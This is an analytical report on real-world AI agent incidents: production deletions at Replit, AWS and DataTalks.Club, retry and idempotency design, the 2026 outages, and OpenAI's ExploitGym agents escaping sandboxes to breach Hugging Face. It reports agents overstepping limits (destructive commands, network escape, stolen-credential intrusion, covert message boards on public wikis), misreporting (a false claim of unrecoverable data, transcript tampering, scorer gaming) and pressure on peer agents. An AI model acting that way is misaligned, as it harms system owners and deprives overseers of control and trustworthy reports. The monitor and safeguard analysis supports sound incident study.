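Agents with permission to change a production system, meaning one that customers or staff are currently using, can do damage during routine work. This can happen without an attacker and outside tests like Microsoft's, where the researchers were trying to cause harm. Software teams usually protect production systems by trying each change on a separate copy first, but in the three cases below, the agents could reach the real system.

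### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit sells a service in which an agent builds and hosts an app from a description in plain English. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told it to change nothing without his permission, but that instruction was only text in the model's input, and nothing in the harness enforced it.

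The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data because Replit's rollback function did not cover databases. He tried the function anyway, and it worked. In the live laboratory, Ash had reported a deletion that had not happened, whereas Replit's agent wrongly reported that a real deletion was permanent. An owner who believes such a report may start rebuilding and overwrite data that was still recoverable, making the loss permanent.

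Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. There is therefore little doubt about what happened or which safeguard was missing, but it is much less clear why the agent issued the command. When Lemkin asked, it wrote that it had "panicked" after seeing empty results. This is weak evidence, because a model produces such an explanation after the event, as a plausible reply to an angry user, and has at best limited access to what determined the earlier command.

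### Kiro and Amazon's access settings

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing provider, in December 2025. According to its unnamed sources, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to fix a problem, and Kiro deleted the environment it was working on to rebuild it.

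Amazon replied that this was user error, not AI error. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one region. It also said that the engineer had broader permissions than intended, that Kiro requests approval by default, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. Amazon denied the newspaper's report that a second incident had affected AWS. It has since required a second person to review access to production systems.

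The two explanations are compatible, because the permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment and Kiro selected that action from the ones available. Amazon is probably right that an engineer with the same permissions *could* have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show how often one would. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to repair a test system. An experienced engineer would probably hesitate to do it to a service in use, though people have made this mistake too. To compare the rates, Amazon would have to give a number of engineers and Kiro runs the same fault and permissions on copies of the system, and count the deletions.

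### A deletion with the owner's own timeline

One of the best-documented deletions of 2026 happened to Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club and published a timeline that includes his own mistakes. On the evening of 26 February, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that keeps a file listing all the infrastructure it manages. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated his account as empty and began creating duplicates of existing infrastructure.

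Grigorev stopped the process and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. He then supplied the old Terraform state file, which the agent put in place. The agent proposed deleting through Terraform, saying this would be cleaner than removing items one at a time. But the old file listed the real course platform, so the deletion removed its database, which held two and a half years of student work, along with the automatic backups. AWS staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored the data about a day later.

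Most of the steps look reasonable in isolation, including the preference for the cleaner method. But the meaning of the list changed when Grigorev supplied the old file. Before that, deleting everything on the list would have removed only the duplicates. A postcondition check would not have helped, because the deletion succeeded. The useful check is to list what the command will remove and compare it with what the owner wants removed, before the command runs. Grigorev now reviews such commands himself.

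### When a request times out

In all three cases, the system at least reported the outcome of the command. On a network, that report can be lost, so an agent whose request times out (no reply arrives within a set time) cannot tell whether the command took effect.

Suppose an agent has to pay 10,000 invoices, and the network loses 5% of messages in each direction. 500 of the requests never reach the bank. The bank makes the other 9,500 payments, but 475 of its confirmations are lost. The agent sees 975 identical timeouts, and in almost half of them the supplier already has the money.

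If the agent repeats all 975 requests once, 95% of them arrive. It pays 475 of the 500 unpaid suppliers, but it also pays about 451 suppliers a second time. If it repeats none, it pays nobody twice but leaves all 500 unpaid. A more capable model would do no better with the same information, because the two kinds of timeout look the same to the agent.

More confirmations do not remove the doubt entirely. This is the two generals problem, which Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber described in 1975 and Jim Gray later named. Two generals will win only if they attack together, and their messengers have to cross enemy territory. The first general proposes attacking at dawn, but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation, but does not know whether the confirmation arrived.

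No finite number of messages can guarantee that both generals attack together. Suppose a plan exists under which neither general ever attacks alone, and consider the case with the fewest delivered messages in which both attack. If the last of those messages is lost, its sender sees no difference and still attacks, so the recipient must attack too or the plan fails. But then both have attacked with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number. The only exception is a plan in which both attack even if no message gets through, in which case they never needed to communicate.

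A payment is easier to coordinate than an attack because the bank can pay as soon as it receives the request, without knowing whether the agent will ever hear about it. If the agent can ask again without causing a second payment, it can keep asking until an answer gets through. With the loss rates above, the chance of hearing nothing after three attempts is 0.0975³, or about one in a thousand, if losses are independent. The agent can never be certain of the outcome by a fixed deadline, but it rarely needs to be.

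### Requests that are safe to repeat

Repeated requests are usually made harmless with an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request and reuses whenever it repeats that request. The bank stores the key with the payment. If the key arrives again, the bank returns the original result without paying again. This would prevent the 451 double payments in the example.

Not every service accepts such keys. The alternative is to check whether the action took effect before trying again, for example by looking for the payment in the account's records. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) combines the two methods in a wrapper, a layer of software between the model and its tools. After an unclear response, the wrapper waits and then runs the check. It reports success if the check returns true and repeats the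 action with the same key if it returns false. If the result is unknown, it checks again while attempts remain.

A check that an action succeeded has to cover the whole intended effect. For an invoice, finding a row in the spreadsheet is not enough, since the service may have created the row and then failed before filling in the amount. A check made too early may also miss an action that succeeded, because many large databases update several copies of their data one after another, and the check may read an old copy.

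Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulator with two office tasks. In one, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulator produced timeouts, delayed updates, partial results and conflicting changes at three frequencies. At the highest, 35% of actions timed out. All the agents used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, with 25 runs for each combination.

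| Task | Fault level | Success, without and with wrapper | Runs with duplicates, without and with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 92%, 100% | 20%, 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 84%, 100% | 44%, 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 64%, 100% | 72%, 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 100%, 100% | 32%, 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 96%, 96% | 52%, 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 96%, 100% | 76%, 20% |

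The invoice results without the wrapper are the most worrying. At the highest fault level, the agent ended with a correct record in 96% of runs, but it had written something twice in 76% of the same runs. A benchmark that scores only the final state would miss the duplicate writes and rate the agent as nearly perfect.

I trust the direction of these results more than their size. The comparison agent had instructions to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would behave without those instructions. The samples are also small. Duplicates in 5 of 25 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 39%. The paper's text describes the fall in duplicates as significant in every setting, but for the customer task at low and medium fault levels the p-values are 0.0502 and 0.0622, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

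The remaining duplicates are also odd, since a service that honours idempotency keys should not produce any when the wrapper repeats a request. One possible reason is that the published procedure, with the limit of one retry used in the tests, repeats the action and then reports failure without checking the second response. A model that receives this report may well start the action again. The code that ran the tests may differ from the published version.

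If the model does start again, the key may not prevent a duplicate payment. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time period. The key therefore changes if the agent restarts the payment in a later period, if a second agent takes over the job, or if the payment reference is reworded. It seems safer to derive the key from something outside the model, such as the supplier's invoice number.

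A separate comparison tested an agent that checked after an unclear response but never retried. It succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for blind retrying. The gap between the first two may be due to chance, but the result gives some support to having an agent stop and report when it can't confirm its action.

### Agents as first responders

Repairing a live system involves many of these uncertain actions in quick succession, usually under time pressure. Companies keep engineers on call to do this. In a blog post, *On-Call is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane argues that agents can now do most of the job. They would receive the alerts, investigate, fix what they can, and call a person only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. Tane founded a company on this idea, so he has an interest in it, but his case is serious because many alerts are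 repetitive and an engineer woken at 3 a.m. also works below their best.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) accepts that agents will resolve many incidents. He treats them as control systems, like autopilots. A controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, so a language model might succeed where simpler automation fails. But complex controllers are hard to predict, and he argues that their unexpected behaviour contributes to the worst accidents, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

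Hochstein expects an incident in which agents meet a fault they can't handle, try to repair it, and make it worse. Engineers would join only after several failed attempts. They would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents were still making changes.

The two mainly disagree about whether an agent will recognise that a problem is beyond it, as Tane's proposal requires. The laboratory evidence is not encouraging, since Ash reset its email set-up when it should have consulted its owner.

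Agents could reduce total downtime even if they make some incidents worse. Suppose a hypothetical company has 100 incidents a year, and its engineers need an hour to resolve each one. If agents resolve 95 of them in ten minutes each and make the other five worse, total downtime still falls unless those five last more than about 17 hours on average. However, an average is the wrong measure if one of the five permanently destroys data. A company could get much of the benefit at lower risk by letting agents investigate freely but carry out only reversible repairs, and by having the harness call a person after the first failed repair. The model's judgement about its own limits would then matter less, because the harness would decide when to call for help.

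### The outages of November 2026

When several large systems failed within a week in November 2026, many people suspected that something like Hochstein's incident had arrived. According to Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, collected what operators and the press had reported about nine of the failures by 18 November:

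| Date | System | Reported trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 (email and office software) | Software defect, with details in Microsoft's own report |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | New router in Arkansas, followed by a flood of connection attempts |
| 13 November | Workday (payroll and staff records) | Services at a backup site wrote to production databases |
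| 13 November | Anthropic | None found |
| 16 November | United Airlines | None found beyond a "systemwide" outage |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in the bank's own hardware systems |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Software patch for security flaws |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | None found |

None of these reports describes an agent causing the failure. The reports attribute Workday's case to a test of the backup site, though it resembles an agent accident because software unexpectedly wrote to live data.

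A more indirect theory blamed the outages on rushed security patches. AI models had been finding software flaws very quickly, and companies were hurrying to fix them before attackers with similar models could use them. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a newspaper report, based on three unnamed people, that bank executives and the NSA had privately given Congress this explanation. According to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026), the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, gave a similar explanation in public, saying that officials had ruled out cyberattacks and believed companies were patching on a much larger scale than before.

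Patching has increased. Stanciuc cites a count of about 1,400 flaws fixed in Microsoft's October update, up from about 170 a year earlier. If each fix carried the same small risk of breaking something, eight times as many fixes would cause about eight times as many failures. But of the nine outages, Hochstein found only one, the NSA's, that anyone had explicitly tied to fixing vulnerabilities. Walker writes that most of the outages had been attributed to patching, which is hard to reconcile with the explanations she then lists for Chase, the FAA and Microsoft.

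The number of failures was not unusual either. Downdetector, a website where users report problems, received nearly 6 million US reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but that figure mostly reflects how many people each outage affected. Walker reports three major outages over 30 days, compared with a typical five. If five is the long-run average, chance alone would produce three or fewer in roughly a quarter of such periods. If AI had recently doubled the average to ten, three or fewer would occur in about one period in a hundred. The count therefore gives no sign of a large recent increase, though it can't exclude a small one. In *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, Gioino (2026) reports that Downdetector's research chief saw "a bit of a coincidence".

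Operators' explanations can also take weeks to settle. The FAA's failure grounded flights across the country for more than four hours. Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026) reports that the agency's head told Congress on 1 December that the trigger was a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line. A contractor instead blamed incompatible routers, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026), and neither explanation involves AI.

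Microsoft's outage has the most detailed record. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's preliminary report. In July, Microsoft updated the gateway servers that handle incoming connections. The update contained a defect that could use up a server's processing power and memory under heavy load. Load tests missed it because they concentrated on machines with fewer processor cores, where the effect was weaker. In November, Microsoft moved Teams traffic onto the same gateways while almost 14% of their capacity was out of service.

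When one server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to the others, which then hit the same defect. Losing 14% of the servers adds about 16% to the load on each of the rest, but more than 80% eventually failed, which would have left the rest with more than five times their usual load. As users' devices tried to reconnect, connection attempts rose as much as 68% above the expected level, according to CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*, and servers that came back online risked being overwhelmed again. Traffic took nearly 18 hours to begin recovering.

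Idempotency keys do not prevent retries from overloading a system, because a harmless repeat still uses capacity. Agents could add many such repeats. If an agent attempts a failing action four times, its harness makes four tries per attempt, and the tool's own software sends four requests per try, one action becomes 64 requests. The usual remedies are to cap the total number of attempts and to increase the wait after each one by a partly random amount.

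Microsoft's account of the cause changed as it investigated. While still restoring service, it said the problem was not related to "cyber or AI / agents" and traced it to an earlier network capacity upgrade (statement reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *Microsoft Outage*). Two days later, its preliminary report identified the July defect. That report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue, while the final report, dated 20 November, attributes it to planned maintenance (Microsoft, 2026). Such revisions are normal after a large failure, but they mean that Microsoft publicly ruled out AI before it had published its current explanation.

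The company may well be right. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer whom Walker interviewed, also saw an ordinary cascading failure of a kind that is decades old. Heer (2026), in *The Microsoft Outage Is a Warning for the World*, objects that a company selling AI tools for software development is hard to trust when it rules them out entirely as a cause. To check the denial, an outsider would need the history of the July update, including whether a model wrote any of it and who reviewed it. That history would not show whether AI affected the outage indirectly, by changing Microsoft's spending and priorities, a possibility that Betteridge (2026) raises in *Ten Blue Links* even if AI played no part in the code.

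## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, could tell that AI agents had broken into its systems, but not whose agents they were. They belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them and did not know that they had left the test environment.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 security tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off safeguards that normally stop them from doing such work. About 95% of the agents involved in the intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access.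 But they all installed software from the same internal service, where an agent could find what others had left.

### Signals before the intrusion

The agents had started using this service in unexpected ways months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, an agent first wrote a file there on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note asking whether anyone else had it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and agents gradually came to use the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had got past the network restrictions and reached the internet.

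An internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access around that time. OpenAI does not describe what the team did in response. A note about a missing file probably looked like a curiosity, since agents often try odd things when a task is broken.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so an alert about apparent attacks was easy to explain. They also did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, which OpenAI did not discover until 5 July.

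Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought the service down. Staff who investigated the outage found unauthorised accounts, took the service offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. They treated the problem as a software flaw and fixed it. According to OpenAI, those leading the response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered, although other staff had seen it in May and June. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight on 8 July.

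### From the new message board to the disclosure

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task started the message board that agents used during the intrusion by posting a request for ideas. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 each. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched never took part.

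On 10 July, an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, agents began extracting data from Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon they could run commands there. About 700 agents joined the attack. They eventually ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but could not identify it. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

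Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports more than 17,000 recorded actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. The company correctly concluded that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but it could not identify the model or the operator. It used AI agents to analyse the log. The commercial models it tried first refused the requests because they contained real attack commands, so staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves.

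The damage was limited, partly by luck. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents accessed five customer datasets that seemed related to security benchmarks, and Hugging Face found no altered software that had reached users. The agents did have permission to make such changes. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Every destructive command it sent to the cloud services was in a rehearsal mode that changes nothing.

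OpenAI read the notice and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the shared service. Agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters before responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

The connection emerged on 20 July, after OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details in files that the agents had stored outside the company and asked Hugging Face to cancel the login details. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights Hugging Face's reply that it had already done so. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

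Nine days passed between the first data extraction and the discovery of who was responsible. Reid and colleagues would call this an open environment, where no authority could demand both Hugging Face's records of the effects and OpenAI's transcripts. The server name in Hugging Face's evidence pointed to OpenAI, but an investigator may reasonably take a company named in an attacker's traffic for another victim.

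### Impossible tasks and a mistaken belief

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible as written because the flaw the agent must use does not lead to the flag. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other.

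The exact number of impossible tasks is unknown, but the benchmark's creators estimate it at 30–40% of the total, or roughly 270 to 360. OpenAI's models had at some point correctly answered all but 198 tasks, so either that estimate is too high or the models reached some of those answers in an unintended way.

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, which made agents less likely to give up harmlessly on impossible tasks. It also gave some agents far more room for reasoning than its products allow. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to find the message board. The tasks also led agents there. Someone trying to break into a program may well look for another version of it, and agents got their software from the shared service. While searching that service, they noticed traces of other agents.

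Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without the intrusion by submitting those flags.

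A false belief spread through a shared store here, as it had in the AI Village, where agents spent four days on an invented mailing list. The mistake was more reasonable this time because the belief came from a real paper. It was also harder to correct, because submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so no agent could test the belief and then continue.

The belief also explains why most of the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had gone there for test solutions. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in how the scorer worked, while 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and getting solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. An AI model classified the motives, and the investigators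 had no time to check its work carefully. The two motives also overlap, since a record of another agent's run could show both a solution and how it was scored.

More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack. In the formula used for Microsoft's tests, *R* = *k* × *p*, this suggests that *p*, the chance that a reader follows a message, was very high, while *k*, the number of readers a message reaches, could be in the hundreds. The share that joined would probably be lower for agents in general, because these 533 had already spent hours on a forbidden board, mostly looking for ways to cheat.

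Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that stayed out of the attack and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would have meant manipulating a real person. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Some saw no way to reach anyone, which a developer could fix by providing a reporting channel. Others decided that reporting was not their job, which a channel alone would not have changed.

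### Roles, rules and signatures

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues call this second agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE[big] began assigning work to other agents, who often passed parts of it on. It issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with it.

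Nobody had given this agent any authority. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain settings, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could own a file or job, and others could post HOLD, STOP or VETO. When a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file from its own copy. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes of a risky proposal, received none and went ahead. Like a timeout, the silence was ambiguous, because it could mean that everyone agreed or that nobody had read the message yet.

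On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Within about an hour, agents began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages, and by the end of the day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. This only partly solved the problem of attribution, because the signatures proved that a message came from whoever had first claimed a name, but not who that was. At least one agent also acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

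Cooperation often broke down. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a complaint that one agent's programs were blocking another's work and that the first agent had ignored requests to pause. Agents also predicted from very few cases when their sandboxes would next restart, and some hurried their plans because of a forecast that proved wrong. Errors like these spread on the board, but agents also corrected some of them there by collecting counterexamples and rejecting the theories.

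### What the group could do that one agent could not

Sharing results matters most when a job has several difficult steps. Suppose an attack takes four steps, and each agent has a 1% chance of finding any one of them. An agent working alone completes all four with probability 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only about one in 140,000. If they share each step as soon as someone finds it, the chance becomes

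(1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰)⁴ ≈ 0.996

or more than 99%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the agents' attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, so the real advantage is smaller. Still, the pattern fits Hugging Face's log, in which most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed but the successful ones built on one another.

The board also made it worthwhile for an agent to run experiments that could end its own run, because other agents could use the results. Some agents recruited volunteers that had little budget left, and occasionally pressured them. One reluctant agent was told that its own chances were already gone and that the information would help hundreds. Several agents crashed or ended their runs in this way. One such experiment revealed part of how the scorer worked, which a lone agent could not have observed because scoring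 began only after the agent had finished.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, but they would need further experiments to judge how difficult some of these were. By 13 July, the group had not found a general way to deceive the scorer, which was its main aim, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

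Discoveries could also outlast the agents that made them. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access, without the two groups needing to exchange messages. Stopping all the earlier agents would not have prevented this unless someone had also removed that material.

### What the investigation could establish

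OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues to examine the agents' behaviour and gave them unusually good access. They had the agents' written reasoning and a copy of the board's 1.2 million entries, most of them file fragments, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. But they had only six days on site, over three visits.

For the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI then provided a wider set of transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators linked 99 to an agent in their transcripts.

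This is a good check because the board and the transcripts are separate records. A result of 99 out of 100 is consistent with a true share as low as about 95%, given sampling error. But the check would miss agents that never wrote to the board, and the investigators know that some agents also communicated elsewhere. Many transcripts were missing short stretches, so the set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

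The wider set changed the findings. Until the third visit, the investigators had thought that PHASEONE was a stage in one of the group's projects, but it was the name of the group's main coordinator. They also learned that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in tests that were easy to spot. They could not rule out more skilful alterations, which might leave no trace. OpenAI, however, writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

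The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators used moments when an agent happened to see a clock to estimate the other times. When they hid known times and tried to predict them, the typical error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test mainly covered stretches with many known times. Such errors can obscure the order of events. If one agent seems to copy another's idea a few minutes later, a small timing error could mean that the apparent copier had it first.

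The investigation's biggest weakness was the amount of text. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares the length of the transcripts to about 10,000 novels, which would take three people nine years to get through if each read one a day. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. They often had to rely on the model's reports, which ran to well over a thousand pages.

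These AI analysts tended to side with the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first had overstated how serious the incident was, partly because the agent had approval from the board, meaning the other agents. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", Albergotti reports.

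GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. A model that reviews its own copies may share their blind spots, much as the judges in Kohli's test made the same mistakes. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, although they found no instance of this. A second review by another company's model would have been a useful check, but most commercial models might have refused, as they did for Hugging Face.

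The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set the dates it covered, could remove confidential information and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their judgement calls. They could not run the research model themselves, so they could read what it had done but not test what it would do under other conditions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, though Wijk and colleagues report its main restriction, that agents should use only the specified flaw.

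### OpenAI's production safeguards

OpenAI maintains that the safeguards in its products would have detected the incident. It says its filters for dangerous security work would have flagged the agents' output on ExploitGym. It also reports that, in preliminary tests, a second model that reviews risky actions before they take effect would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it examined. When agents ran with the instructions and harness of an OpenAI product, the company says, their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold.

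The result for the filters is the weakest evidence, because the filters would have flagged the assigned work as well as the intrusion. With them on, nobody could have run the test as intended. Wijk and colleagues, who did not assess the safeguards, also think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

The reviewing model is more relevant because it looks at individual actions. OpenAI tested it after the event, on transcripts already known to contain an attack, and does not report how many harmless actions it would also have stopped. Detection also depends on staff acting on alerts, and on 27 June they had an alert but let the run continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules and now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

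The effect of the hundredfold reduction on a group is uncertain. Applied directly to the 700 attackers, it would leave about seven. That might be too few to keep the board going, but a single agent found the login details that the others used. OpenAI measured how often a model attacks outside systems and reports no test of a group sharing a board.

### Security, training or the group

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, written before the August reports, emphasises how ordinary the failure was. A test with reduced safeguards had a connection that nobody had properly closed, and the agents had plenty of time to find it. Only the network can enforce a boundary that a model has been told to stay inside. The warning signs and many of OpenAI's remedies, such as stricter isolation and faster shutdown, support this reading.

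The security explanation does not explain why the agents tried to leave the sandbox. OpenAI closed the route it knew about in early July, and the agents found another almost as soon as testing resumed. A determined human attacker might have done the same, so this does not refute the security explanation, but it does raise the standard a sandbox has to meet. Isolation also does not work for agents that need the internet to do their work.

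In its own analysis, OpenAI puts more weight on training. Some agents received rewards during training for solutions they had obtained by going outside the task. One was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. The frequency of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious forms increased sharply.

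These trends make the explanation plausible but do not prove it. OpenAI searched for them after it knew what to look for, and an increase during training does not show that the intrusion would not have happened without those rewards. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the account comes only from OpenAI. The problem also extends beyond one experimental model, since GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion and Anthropic's Claude models entered real systems during security exercises the same year.

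A third interpretation is that the new element was the group itself. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation. Agents took up goals they had read on the board, worked on problems that would not help with their own tasks and sometimes gave up their own chances to help the others. Testing one agent alone would not reveal this behaviour.

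But some agents were willing to break the rules before much of a group had formed. On 13 May, an agent that needed a missing file tried to get it with someone else's exposed Hugging Face login. The later group gave agents with this willingness a common project and a way to keep one another's discoveries, but it probably did not create the willingness. This also fits the training explanation.

An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could give the same model the same impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the network, with the board available in half of the runs. Training would be the better explanation if agents without the board attacked outside systems about as often as agents with it, and the group would be the better explanation if such attacks nearly disappeared. Researchers can in principle recreate these conditions, unlike those on the afternoon of the flash crash. But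 OpenAI has deactivated the research model and restricted access to its weights, so for now other researchers would have to use a different model. A difference in the results could then come from the model as well as the board.

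## What outsiders can establish: the German wiki posts and the incident counts

The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could read the agents' transcripts, but the owner of an affected website usually has only the traces the agents left behind. Another OpenAI case shows how much outsiders can learn from such traces. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues), published on 4 September 2026, reported about 18,000 posts that AI agents had made between May and July on little-used public wikis that visitors can edit.

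### What the wiki recorded

Most of the posts were on DSE wiki, a German-language programming site that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The site keeps a copy of every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could reconstruct most of the pages that a moderator had deleted. Its visitor logs are also public.

Agents tried to edit a different wiki on 11 May and made their first successful edit to DSE wiki on 24 May. At first they posted lists of useful links. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that a moderator began cleaning up on 2 June. Activity jumped on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week, and the agents began writing to one another. One noticed the order in which the moderator was deleting pages and made a backup for the others. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a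 short burst on 1 and 2 July.

The wiki's moderator noticed the posts within ten days, but deleting pages did not stop the agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, wrongly writes that nobody noticed until late August.

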